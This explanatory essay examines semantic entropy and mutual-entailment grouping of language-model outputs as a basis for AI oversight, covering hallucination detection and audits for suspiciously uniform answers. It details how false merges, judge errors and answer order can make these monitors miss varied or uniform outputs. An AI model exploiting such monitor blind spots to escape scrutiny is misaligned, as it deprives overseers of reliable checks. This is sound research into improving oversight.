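# What counts as saying the same thing when AI oversight depends on sameness of meaning

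## Why would overseeing a language model require a test of same meaning?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one. A procedure that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer to the same question every time. Chat systems commonly use sampling instead, which picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities. If such a system is asked the same question ten times, it will often return ten different strings of words.

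That variation is useful to anyone overseeing the model, whether an engineer deciding which answers to show a user or an auditor checking a model before release. Whether ten answers agree or differ is evidence about the model, but the overseer first has to decide what counts as agreeing. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which look different but mean the same price. Most of machine learning doesn't have this problem. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, observe that an image in class 17 is not also in class 29, whereas a sentence usually means the same as many other sentences.

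Answers with nearly the same wording can also differ in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. A comparison of spelling would rate those answers nearly identical. An overseer needs to know how many different things the model said in its ten answers, and comparing strings won't show this. Semantic monitoring is oversight that compares or groups outputs by meaning and acts on the result.

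### Entailment as the test

The usual test of same meaning is based on entailment. Sentence A entails sentence B if a reader can infer B from A or, on a stricter definition, if B is true in every possible situation where A is true. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the second doesn't entail the first, since the animals might be cows standing in a yard. Kuhn and colleagues build their method on mutual entailment (also called bidirectional entailment), counting two sentences as having the same meaning when each entails the other. On the strict definition, the two sentences must be true in exactly the same situations.

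Software that has to settle this for ordinary sentences uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. People also use the name for models trained to do the task. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected about 570,000 pairs. Workers saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption about the two dogs, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so that pair is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the original caption.

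The workers applied a looser standard than the strict definition. Their instructions let them use whatever they knew about the world, so the collection records what readers would normally conclude. For example, all five annotators judged that "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", although the males could be boys. Readers also don't always agree. When Bowman and colleagues gathered five labels each for about 57,000 pairs, at least three annotators agreed on 98% of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%.

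Some labels also depend on a convention about whether two sentences refer to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences concern the same boat. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by tying both sentences of a pair to one photo, but this narrowed the subject matter. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, complained that words such as "should" were "rare enough to be irrelevant to task performance" in the caption data. They assembled 433,000 more pairs from ten genres, including government documents, telephone conversations and fiction. Kuhn and colleagues took their entailment judgements from a model trained on this second collection. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used a general-purpose language model instead, showing it the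 original question with two answers and asking whether the first answer entails the second.

### From pairs to groups to a number

Besides verdicts on pairs, the overseer wants the ten answers divided into meaning groups, which are sets of outputs that a method treats as saying the same thing. (Papers call these semantic clusters or classes.) Pairwise verdicts yield a clean division when the relation behind them is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive (everything matches itself), symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A), and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). "Born in the same year as" has all three properties, so it sorts any crowd into groups by birth year, with each person in exactly one. "Lives within a mile of" is not transitive, so it gives no natural way to divide the people living along a road into groups.

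Strict mutual entailment is transitive. If A and B are true in exactly the same situations, and B and C are too, then so are A and C. This doesn't guarantee that a trained NLI model's verdicts are transitive.

Once the answers are in groups, the overseer can measure how scattered they are. The standard measure is entropy, the average surprise in a random outcome. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

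H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½, and log₂ ½ is −1, so its entropy is exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads seven times in ten has 0.88 bits. A coin with two heads has none, because nobody learns anything from tossing it.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers when they are grouped by meaning instead of by wording. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with a model that, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Grouped by wording, there are three outcomes and the entropy is 1.36 bits, more than a fair coin toss. Grouped by meaning, the two Paris answers count as one, so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.47 bits. An overseer should care about the second figure, because "Paris" and "It's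 Paris" differ only in wording.

### What overseers use the groups for

Kuhn and colleagues devised semantic entropy to flag unreliable answers. Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When the score is high, a system can decline the question, warn the user or look the matter up, and Liang and colleagues add that it can ask the user to clarify. Farquhar and colleagues present this as progress on part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on questions where people cannot easily check the answers. The score measures only how much the answers vary in meaning, so a model that gives the same false answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero.

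In an audit, low semantic entropy can be a warning sign. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, look for models whose answers on a sensitive topic, such as vaccination or a particular public figure, are unusually uniform and also unlike the answers of other models. They group each model's answers by mutual entailment, pick out the models with low semantic entropy, and compare a representative answer from each with those of its peers. They treat a flag as a reason for further review and draw no conclusion from it about anyone's intent. *VISTA* (2026) applies the same kind of audit to models that take images as well as text.

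Other methods reconcile answers from several prompts or several models, which requires determining which answers match. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) has a model restate a question in several ways, samples answers to every version, and pools all the answers before grouping them. By default, it groups them using embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, though mutual entailment could be used instead. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools the answers of different models and sorts them into equivalence classes. On a multiple-choice question, two answers go in the same class if they select the same option, even if their reasoning differs.

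Measuring the diversity of claims also requires a test of same meaning. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models narrow the range of claims that people encounter. They have models write about a topic, break the text into single claims, and group claims that entail each other. They then take the exponential of the entropy, which converts it to an effective count of distinct claims. A model with eight equally common claims scores 8, and a model that repeats one of the eight most of the time scores much less. (The Paris answers above would score about 1.4.) *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates a related quantity, the number of different meanings in a model's answers to a question.

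### False splits and false merges

Errors in the grouping affect all of these uses. A false split puts two outputs with the same meaning in different groups, as when a program separates "10 cents" from the same sum in figures. A false merge puts two outputs with different meanings in one group, as when KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D end up together. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these errors push a confidence score in opposite directions, because splits inflate the apparent disagreement and merges hide it. In the Paris example, a false split between "Paris" and "It's Paris" raises the entropy from 0.47 bits back to 1.36, while a false merge of London with Paris lowers it to zero.

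The harm done by wrongly splitting or merging answers depends on what the overseer is doing. If the overseer flags scattered answers, a false split raises a false alarm, and a person checks a sound answer or the system withholds it. A false merge leaves scattered answers unflagged. If an auditor is looking for uniformity, falsely merging a model's own answers makes the model look more uniform than it is, which can raise a false suspicion. But if the auditor's software then merges that model's answer with the different answers of its peers, the auditor misses the divergence that the audit was meant to find. In a diversity count, false splits raise the total and false merges lower it.

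False merges are also harder for a reviewer to catch than false splits, and this probably matters more than the arithmetic. After a false split, a reviewer who reads one answer from each group will see both answers and can join them. After a false merge, the reviewer may see only the common answer and never the rare one grouped with it. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, for example, represents each group by its most frequent response, and Min and colleagues compare models through one answer from each model's largest group.

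### Differences that matter

Many differences between answers are safe to ignore, and the people who write grouping instructions specify which ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its grouping model to disregard hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" goes in the same group as the unhedged statement. *VISTA* tells its judge to ignore the level of detail. These choices get harder as the subject gets more serious. For medical questions, *Calibrated?* (2026) tells its grouping model to join answers that recommend the same drug class and to separate answers that recommend different drugs, but answers that recommend two different drugs from the same class fit both instructions. The paper acknowledges that grouping open-ended answers is "inherently underdetermined" because several divisions may be valid at different levels of abstraction.

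An overseer most needs to preserve value-relevant distinctions, which are differences between outputs that bear on what someone permits, intends, owes, risks or endorses. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that can take actions on a computer, is asked to tidy a shared drive. In some samples it writes "I may delete these files" and in others "I should delete these files". If "may" expresses permission, the agent is also free to leave the files alone, whereas "should" implies that leaving them alone would be a failure. Anyone deciding whether to let the agent run unattended would want to know which one it would act on.

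Strict mutual entailment keeps "may" and "should" apart, because whoever should do a thing presumably may do it, but the reverse does not follow. For claims drawn from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser check, which counts two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They reasonably chose it because their NLI model was missing some genuine entailments. If the same check were applied to an agent's plans, a use they never proposed, it would put "may" and "should" in one group as long as the NLI model detected the one-way inference.

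Kuhn and colleagues grant that theories of meaning are contested, but argue that for a specific model and a specific deployment one can set aside many of the difficulties. That seems fair for questions about capital cities. Liang and colleagues are more cautious, writing that an observation of meaning is "only as faithful as the implementation" of the sameness relation behind it. Much oversight now relies on one such relation, mutual entailment. Can it reliably group what models write, and if not, what does oversight miss?

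## How does grouping by mutual entailment work, and how well does it match human judgement?

Kuhn and colleagues compute semantic entropy by sampling a model's answers, grouping them by meaning and taking the entropy of the groups. The sampling and arithmetic are fairly routine, so the quality of the result depends mostly on how well the answers are grouped.

### From a question to a number

The software first asks the model the same question several times. Kuhn and colleagues took ten answers per question, having found that more made little difference. How much the answers vary depends partly on the temperature, a setting that rescales the model's probabilities before the decoding procedure picks each token. Temperatures below 1 favour the most likely tokens more strongly, while those above 1 give unlikely tokens a better chance. If the temperature is too low, all ten answers are alike even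 when the model is uncertain, and if it is too high, many answers are wrong or make no sense. Kuhn and colleagues chose 0.5.

Next, the software compares the answers in pairs. It puts the question in front of each answer, as in "What is the capital of France? Paris", because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and can't entail anything. It joins two of these texts with a special token between them and runs the NLI model to label the pair, then swaps the texts and runs the model again. Two answers count as the same only if both runs return entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa as the NLI model. It is so much smaller than the model under test that comparing a pair takes less time than generating a single token.

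The software builds the groups one answer at a time. The first answer opens a group. The software compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, adds it to a group if it matches that group's first member, and opens a new group if it matches none. Ten answers that all match need nine comparisons and ten that all differ need 45, and each comparison takes two runs of the NLI model. Checking only the first member is a shortcut that assumes matching is transitive, so that an answer matching the first member also matches the rest.

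Finally, the software adds up probabilities. Write x for the question and s for an answer. The probability of the answer, p(s | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of a meaning group c is the sum of p(s | x) over the answers in it, and the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups.

In the Paris example, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Kuhn and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With each wording counted separately, the entropy is

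−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 = 0.94.

The NLI model finds that "Paris" and "It's Paris" entail each other, so they form one group with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33.

These values equal the 1.36 and 0.47 bits given earlier. Kuhn and colleagues compare this example with one where the three answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", with the same three probabilities. No answers merge, so the entropy stays at 0.94 nats.

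An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer has a tiny probability even when the model's uncertainty about the content is low. To correct for this, Kuhn and colleagues sometimes average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them. This made a large difference on a dataset with some long answers and no difference on one where nearly all the answers were short.

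Their formula for estimating the entropy from samples is also a little odd. It averages −log p(c | x) over the groups with equal weight. Read literally, it gives the Paris example a score of (0.105 + 2.303) / 2 = 1.20, because London counts as much as Paris. Later implementations weight each group by its probability. For example, *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) rescales the group probabilities to sum to one and then applies the entropy formula itself, which again gives 0.33.

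### What the number predicts

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could predict which answers were wrong. They ran language models from the OPT family, in sizes up to 30 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. TriviaQA asks trivia questions that the model answers from memory, mostly in a word or short phrase. CoQA asks questions about a passage that the model can read.

Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.828 on TriviaQA and 0.767 on CoQA, while length-adjusted entropy over wordings scored 0.802 and 0.753. Grouping by meaning therefore added only 0.026 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on CoQA. Counting the groups did almost as well on TriviaQA, with 0.79, because the model's ten answers fell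 into 3.9 groups on average when it got a question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right.

The choice of temperature can matter as much as the grouping. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted the temperature to data instead of setting it in advance. For a small Qwen model on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.76 at a temperature of 1, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.865 at the fitted value.

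Farquhar and colleagues revised the method in 2024. Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal its token probabilities, so one version of the revised method estimates each group's probability by counting the answers in it. If nine of ten sampled answers are Paris, that group gets a probability of 0.9. The revision also moved from short phrases to whole sentences and used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, both the counting version and the version that uses token probabilities track how often models hallucinate when answering questions, and in its own experiments the two gave almost the same distributions over groups.

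Estimating entropy from ten answers tends to understate it, because rare meanings may never turn up. If there are five possible meanings, with the second most common half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on, the rarest appears on average 0.9 times in ten samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* ranked eleven uncertainty methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and semantic entropy came between seventh and eleventh. Two estimates of how many different meanings the model could produce were among the leaders. Later methods have outperformed the original formula, but several still use an NLI model to classify pairs of answers.

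### Variants of the test

The answer "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but "Paris" doesn't entail "Paris, on the Seine", so strict mutual entailment puts them in separate groups. The looser check that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies accepts one-way entailment, so it would group them together.

How much difference this makes depends on how often entailment runs only one way. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) found that one-way and two-way entailment were about equally common, both in its own collection of sentence pairs and in SICK, an older one. On text like that, the looser check would merge about twice as many pairs as the strict one.

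A designer could also run the NLI model in one direction only, from the new answer to the first member of the group. This halves the work, but the result then depends on which answer came first. "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris" but not the reverse, so the two would share a group only if "Paris" came first.

The judge can also be a general-purpose language model. Farquhar and colleagues used one with a prompt that allowed only the three NLI labels as a reply. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) computed semantic entropy once with DeBERTa as the judge and once with Llama. Commercial judges can become unavailable. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, so *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* had to use GPT-4o-mini with the same prompt.

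*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* replaces the entailment test with labels. A judge model is given the question, one answer and a list of the labels it has created so far, such as the names of cities. It either picks a label from the list or writes a new one, which must be "as short and specific as possible". Every answer that amounts to "I don't know" gets the label "Unknown". This takes one call per answer, regardless of the number of groups. The judge also decides which differences count, because a short label has to leave things out. In the paper's main experiments, the model that wrote the answers also judged them.

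Whatever the judge, the software needs a rule for when an answer joins a group:

- Match the first member. The new answer joins a group if it matches the answer that opened it. This is the rule of Kuhn and colleagues, and it needs the fewest comparisons.
- Match any member. The new answer joins a group if it matches at least one answer already in it. The software may have to check every member before it can rule a group out.
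- Merge everything linked by a chain. The software compares all the pairs (45 of them for ten answers), links those that match, and treats any set of answers connected by links as one group.

The three rules can produce different groups, and the groups can sometimes depend on the order of the answers, because the judge's verdicts are not always transitive. If they were, all three rules would produce the same groups.

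*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) avoids forming groups. The method fixes one answer from the model as the anchor, gets one or two more answers by other routes (a different prompt, or a model from another family), and compares each only with the anchor. It acts automatically only if they all agree. This is enough for deciding whether to trust a single answer, but it can't show how many different things the model might have said.

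### Checks against human labels

Kuhn and colleagues checked the NLI model by labelling 300 samples from each dataset by hand for whether answers from a 13-billion-parameter OPT model meant the same thing. The NLI model's judgements matched their labels on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and about 95% of the CoQA samples (95.5% in the main text, 95.3% in the appendix). The paper doesn't divide the errors into false splits and false merges, so it is hard to tell whether they would raise or lower the entropy.

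An accuracy of 92.7% per comparison can still leave errors in many questions, because each question needs several comparisons. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing. The software makes nine comparisons, and if each were right 92.7% of the time independently of the others, all nine would be right only about half the time. The true share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster on the same difficult questions. But even one error matters. If the software wrongly puts one of the ten answers in a group of its own, the counting version of semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.33, just as it would if that answer had been "London".

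Accuracy fell sharply when the answers became less coherent. Kuhn and colleagues labelled another 100 verdicts on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, many of which were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the NLI model was right on only 61%. At high temperatures on CoQA, semantic entropy also did worse than length-adjusted entropy over wordings. Few overseers would run a system at 1.5, but they use semantic entropy to detect answers that vary a lot, and these results are some evidence that the grouping gets less accurate as answers vary more.

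Other errors occur at ordinary temperatures. Lamb and colleagues report that standard NLI models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", which is a false split, and often match dates that are close but different, such as 20 December 1988 and 19 December 1988, which is a false merge. They fixed both by converting numbers to digits and dates to a standard format before grouping, but this kind of fix works well only for errors that someone has already noticed.

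*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* defends its own grouping by citing an accuracy of about 94% for language-model judges on short factual questions, which it credits to Lamb and colleagues. It adds that most of the errors are long-winded refusals wrongly split into separate groups. The figure doesn't easily carry over to the paper's own method, in which a Qwen model sorts answers under labels. In their main experiments, Lamb and colleagues group answers by mutual entailment with a DeBERTa model, as Kuhn and colleagues did, and they cite an additional experiment to support that choice. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* doesn't measure how accurately its Qwen model sorts answers, so an overseer who wants to know would have to measure it.

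### Checking merges and whole groups

Chejarla checked only the pairs of answers that a model had merged. A small NLI model judged 297,463 pairs of answers to questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, and merged 9,812 of them. A single rater read a random 200 of the merged pairs and found 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. With a sample of that size, the true rate of clearly wrong merges could plausibly be between 5% and 13%.

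Ten of the 16 wrong merges joined short names of different things, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", or "bagpuss" and "casper". Chejarla thinks a larger NLI model would probably avoid most of these errors, but the study used the small model because DeBERTa-large was too slow for so many pairs. An audit of merged pairs can't detect false splits, so the 8% is not comparable with the error rate in Kuhn and colleagues' check.

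Chejarla also compared grouping by entailment with exact matching that ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles. On these two datasets, AUROC was 1.1 to 2.6 points lower with entailment than with exact matching for every method that relied on agreement between answers. For semantic entropy with five samples, it was 0.808 with entailment and 0.824 with exact matching. When answers are short names, grouping them with a weak NLI model can therefore work worse than exact matching.

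*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compared whole groupings rather than single verdicts. Its test set has 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers into groups. For each pair of answers, the study checked whether a grouping method and the person agreed on keeping the two together or apart. It tested mutual entailment with two judges. It also tested embeddings, mostly counting two answers as close if they fell within a fixed radius.

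| Grouping method | Agreement, questions where the person found several meanings | Agreement, questions where the person found one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, language model as judge | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Mutual entailment, NLI model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Embeddings, no fixed radius | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The right-hand column is more informative. When the person put all the answers to a question in one group, the only possible mistake was a false split, so on those questions the language model wrongly separated about 20% of the pairs and the NLI model about 11%. On questions with several meanings, both models disagreed with the person on about 15% of pairs, roughly twice the error rate that Kuhn and colleagues found on TriviaQA. The tests differ in too many ways to say why, though questions with many acceptable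 answers seem harder to group.

The NLI model did about as well as the language model even though it saw the answers without the question. Embeddings came close with a good radius but did much worse with a bad one. An overseer with no human labels would have trouble knowing which radius was good.

### Longer answers

Almost all of this evidence comes from short answers to factual questions. Researchers sensibly chose these because people can usually agree on whether a short answer is right. Lamb and colleagues say they used them partly because correctness is well defined for short answers, unlike for summaries or creative writing. But overseers also want to group plans, explanations and recommendations, and the method did much worse in the few tests on such material.

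*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* tested entailment judgements on 55 pairs of steps from solutions that language models had written for MacGyver, a set of practical problems that call for improvisation. Three people judged whether each pair showed entailment, and the majority found it in 26 pairs. The best of five NLI models matched the majority on 78% of pairs, and GPT-4o matched it on 73%. Two other NLI models scored 52.7%, the same as answering "no" to every pair, and the worst scored 47%, about the same as always answering "yes".

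The test is small, so the best model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 66% to 87%. The researchers then used that model for their grouping because it had scored highest on these pairs, and choosing a model this way tends to overstate its accuracy. The human judges also assessed whether entailment was present, which is not quite the same as whether two steps mean the same thing. Even so, the models that did no better than a constant answer included BART and RoBERTa, two widely used NLI models that had trained on the collection used to train Kuhn and colleagues' model. High accuracy on trivia is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on plans.

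*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) ran into similar trouble when it tried grouping models' free-form recommendations by mutual entailment, to measure how consistently they recommend actions in a crisis. The method didn't work in preliminary tests. It then switched to the looser check of Farquhar and colleagues, but the software still put the paper's two example texts in separate groups, which was the problem the switch was meant to fix.

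False splits are likely with long answers. Two paragraphs entail each other only if every detail in each follows from the other, and independently written paragraphs nearly always differ in some detail. If every answer ends up in its own group, semantic entropy is at its maximum whatever the model said, and an overseer learns nothing from it. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in biographies by first breaking the text into single claims. It is less obvious how to break up a plan, because much of its meaning lies in how the steps fit together.

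### Disagreement between people

All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with a set of human labels assumed to be correct. But people disagree about entailment, which limits what we can conclude from the figures.

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.61 between its three annotators on the 55 pairs of problem-solving steps, and 0.49 for the two who agreed least. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Because the labels were split almost evenly, 0.61 means that two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of pairs. All three agreed on roughly 70%, so a two-to-one vote decided the "correct" label for about 30% of pairs.

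People disagree about entailment even when the sentences are simpler. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* collected ten judgements of each sentence pair and found agreement on entailment in line with the 84% reported for SICK. People agreed more about contradiction, at 94%. For most of the relations studied, including entailment, they also agreed more readily that a relation was absent than that it was present. In its first analysis, the study dropped pairs on which the annotators were evenly divided and counted a relation as present only if at least 60% of them saw it. This gives cleaner labels, but a model that scores well on them hasn't been tested on many of the hardest cases.

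Clearer instructions improve agreement to some extent. In *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment*, Turney and Mohammad (2014) each labelled the same word pairs under two definitions of entailment. They agreed on 81% of the labels when the definition depended on how the two words' meanings were related, and on 89% when it depended on whether one word could be substituted for the other. They suspected that the substitution test was more objective but left out important cases of entailment. Similarly, if grouping instructions for an overseer define "the same" narrowly, the labels will be more consistent but may miss similarities the overseer cares about.

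Most checks on grouping don't measure this disagreement. One person labelled Chejarla's merged pairs, and one person sorted the answers in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Kuhn and colleagues report a single set of labels, and a second labeller might have produced a different one. Their 92.7% agreement with that set is higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other in most of these studies, which is possible because trivia answers are easier to compare than general sentences.

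The models used as judges in these tests are small or old by current standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer outright mistakes, such as grouping a kiwano with a kiwi. But a better model can't settle the cases where careful people disagree. Somebody has to decide which differences count in those cases, and the right decision depends on what the overseer is trying to catch.

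## Why can A match B and B match C when A does not match C?

*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) proves that strict mutual entailment is transitive, but the verdicts of an NLI model need not be. Kuhn and colleagues, whose grouping shortcut relies on transitivity, concede in an appendix that it can fail because the NLI model makes some mistakes and sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent. The set of groups may then not be unique, and it "might depend on the order in which the comparisons are made". They say this "does not pose a noticeable problem", because the matches usually look clear-cut when they read the outputs, and they leave the issue for future algorithms.

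This reassurance rests on inspecting outputs, which can reveal a false merge but not whether another order would have produced different groups. Checking that would mean shuffling the answers, grouping them again and comparing the scores. The test would need no human labels and little computing, yet nobody seems to have published one for semantic entropy. We can still work out how large the effect of order could be and when to expect it.

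### Five answers in a row

Suppose a user asks a model whether two drugs are safe to take together, and the model has five equally likely answers:

1. They are safe.
2. They are generally safe.
3. They are usually safe if you take care.
4. They can be risky, so take care.
5. They are risky.

Suppose also that the judge matches each answer only with its neighbours in this list. If the software compares each new answer with the first member of every group, the result depends on which answers come first.

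| Rule and order of arrival | Groups | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First member; 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 and 2; 3 and 4; 5 | 1.05 |
| First member; 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 | 2, 3 and 4; 1; 5 | 0.95 |
| First member; 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 and 3; 4 and 5 | 0.67 |
| Merge by chain; any order | all five together | 0 |

The five answers can be sorted in 120 different orders. If an answer that matches two groups joins the older one, 32 orders give groups of 2, 2 and 1, 24 give groups of 3, 1 and 1, and 64 give groups of 3 and 2. The answers and the judge's verdicts are the same in every order, but the entropy varies by up to 0.38, which is more than the 0.33 added by one stray "London" among ten answers.

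Merging by chain removes the dependence on order but gives a worse result. The overseer sees an entropy of zero, as if the model had given the same answer every time, even though its answers range from "safe" to "risky".

Order can also change a decision. In their audit for suspiciously uniform answers, Min and colleagues sample six answers to each prompt, compare answers with the first member of each group, and look for entropies of at most 0.3. With six answers, any split at all gives an entropy of at least 0.45, so a prompt meets this condition only if all six answers land in one group. (Their results fit this arithmetic. They flag 14 cases whether the threshold is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and 17 when it is 0.5.)

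Suppose the judge matches every pair of the six answers except one. If either member of that pair comes first, the other ends up in a group of its own and the audit flags nothing. If any of the other four comes first, all six go together and the model looks suspicious. The audit would therefore miss the uniformity in one order out of three. Min and colleagues state that they treat equivalence as transitive, and they rely on this assumption when they process the answers in sequence.

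### Mistakes by the judge

When A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C, the simplest explanation is that the judge got a pair wrong. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Macaw, an older question-answering model, which answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?", but no to "Does a magpie have wings?"

A judge that is right about most pairs can still often match A with B and B with C but not A with C. Suppose three answers all mean the same, and each of the three verdicts is independently right 92.7% of the time, the rate Kuhn and colleagues found on TriviaQA. The chance that exactly one verdict is wrong, which leaves two matches and one mismatch, is about 19%. Real errors are probably not independent, and this can make the verdicts more consistent. For example, if the judge misreads one answer and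 rejects every pair that contains it, the resulting groups are wrong but the verdicts are transitive. An overseer therefore can't tell from accuracy on pairs how often transitivity fails, and somebody has to check triples.

In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested NLI models built on BERT, an earlier relative of the DeBERTa model that Kuhn and colleagues used. They drew 100,000 triples of sentences from photo captions and checked the models' labels against rules that must hold whatever the sentences mean. For example, if P entails H and H entails Z, then P must entail Z, and if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. Two further rules cover neutral labels. The models broke a rule in about 15% of the triples where one applied, or 17.5% for a model trained only on the ten-genre collection used to train Kuhn and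 colleagues' judge.

More labelled data did not reduce violations. A model trained on 5% of the caption pairs broke the rules in 14.8% of cases, and one trained on all of them did so in 14.9%. Penalizing violations during training removed most of them, so the models could evidently learn to be consistent, but they hadn't learned this from labels on separate pairs. The rate of about 15% covers all four rules, only one of which concerns a chain of entailments, so it doesn't measure how often grouping goes wrong.

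Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, asked whether a model that can make two inferences separately can also combine them. The first inference goes from "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" to "A boy was playing a guitar". The second goes from that sentence to "A kid was playing a guitar". A model that combines the two should be able to infer the last sentence directly from the first.

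They trained BERT on the separate steps and tested it on the combinations. With sentences based on captions, it correctly judged 99% and 89% of held-out examples of the two kinds of step. It also accepted every combination in which both steps hold. But when the first step held and the second didn't, it was right only 9% of the time, while people were right 99% of the time. One such pair goes from "Someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device" to a sentence about a boy playing in the mud. The model had apparently learned that verbs such as "realized" and "remembered" signal entailment, and it mostly ignored what came after them.

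That error doesn't violate transitivity, which only constrains chains whose steps all hold, but it creates false links that can join with true ones to form chains. A BERT model trained only on the ten-genre collection made the other kind of error, rejecting valid combinations. It missed about 14% of those based on captions and 34% of those based on artificial sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Some of these misses probably came from misjudging a single step, since this model was poor at the steps too. Adding some combined examples to the training data fixed the errors on similar combinations. But it helped even when the training data left out one of the two kinds of step, so the models seem to have memorized the combined pattern instead of learning to chain inferences.

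Recent work on language models as judges mostly measures other kinds of consistency. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) checked whether models that say A contradicts B also say B contradicts A. In 49 of 495 cases, they did not. Several studies test whether preferences are transitive. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) found that models' choices become less transitive as the number of items grows. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites evidence that intransitive rankings are more common with smaller models and with complex or subjective tasks. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models choose between situations involving different moral violations. At the four most severe levels, with each pair shown in both orders, Llama 4's choices broke transitivity in seven of eight sets.

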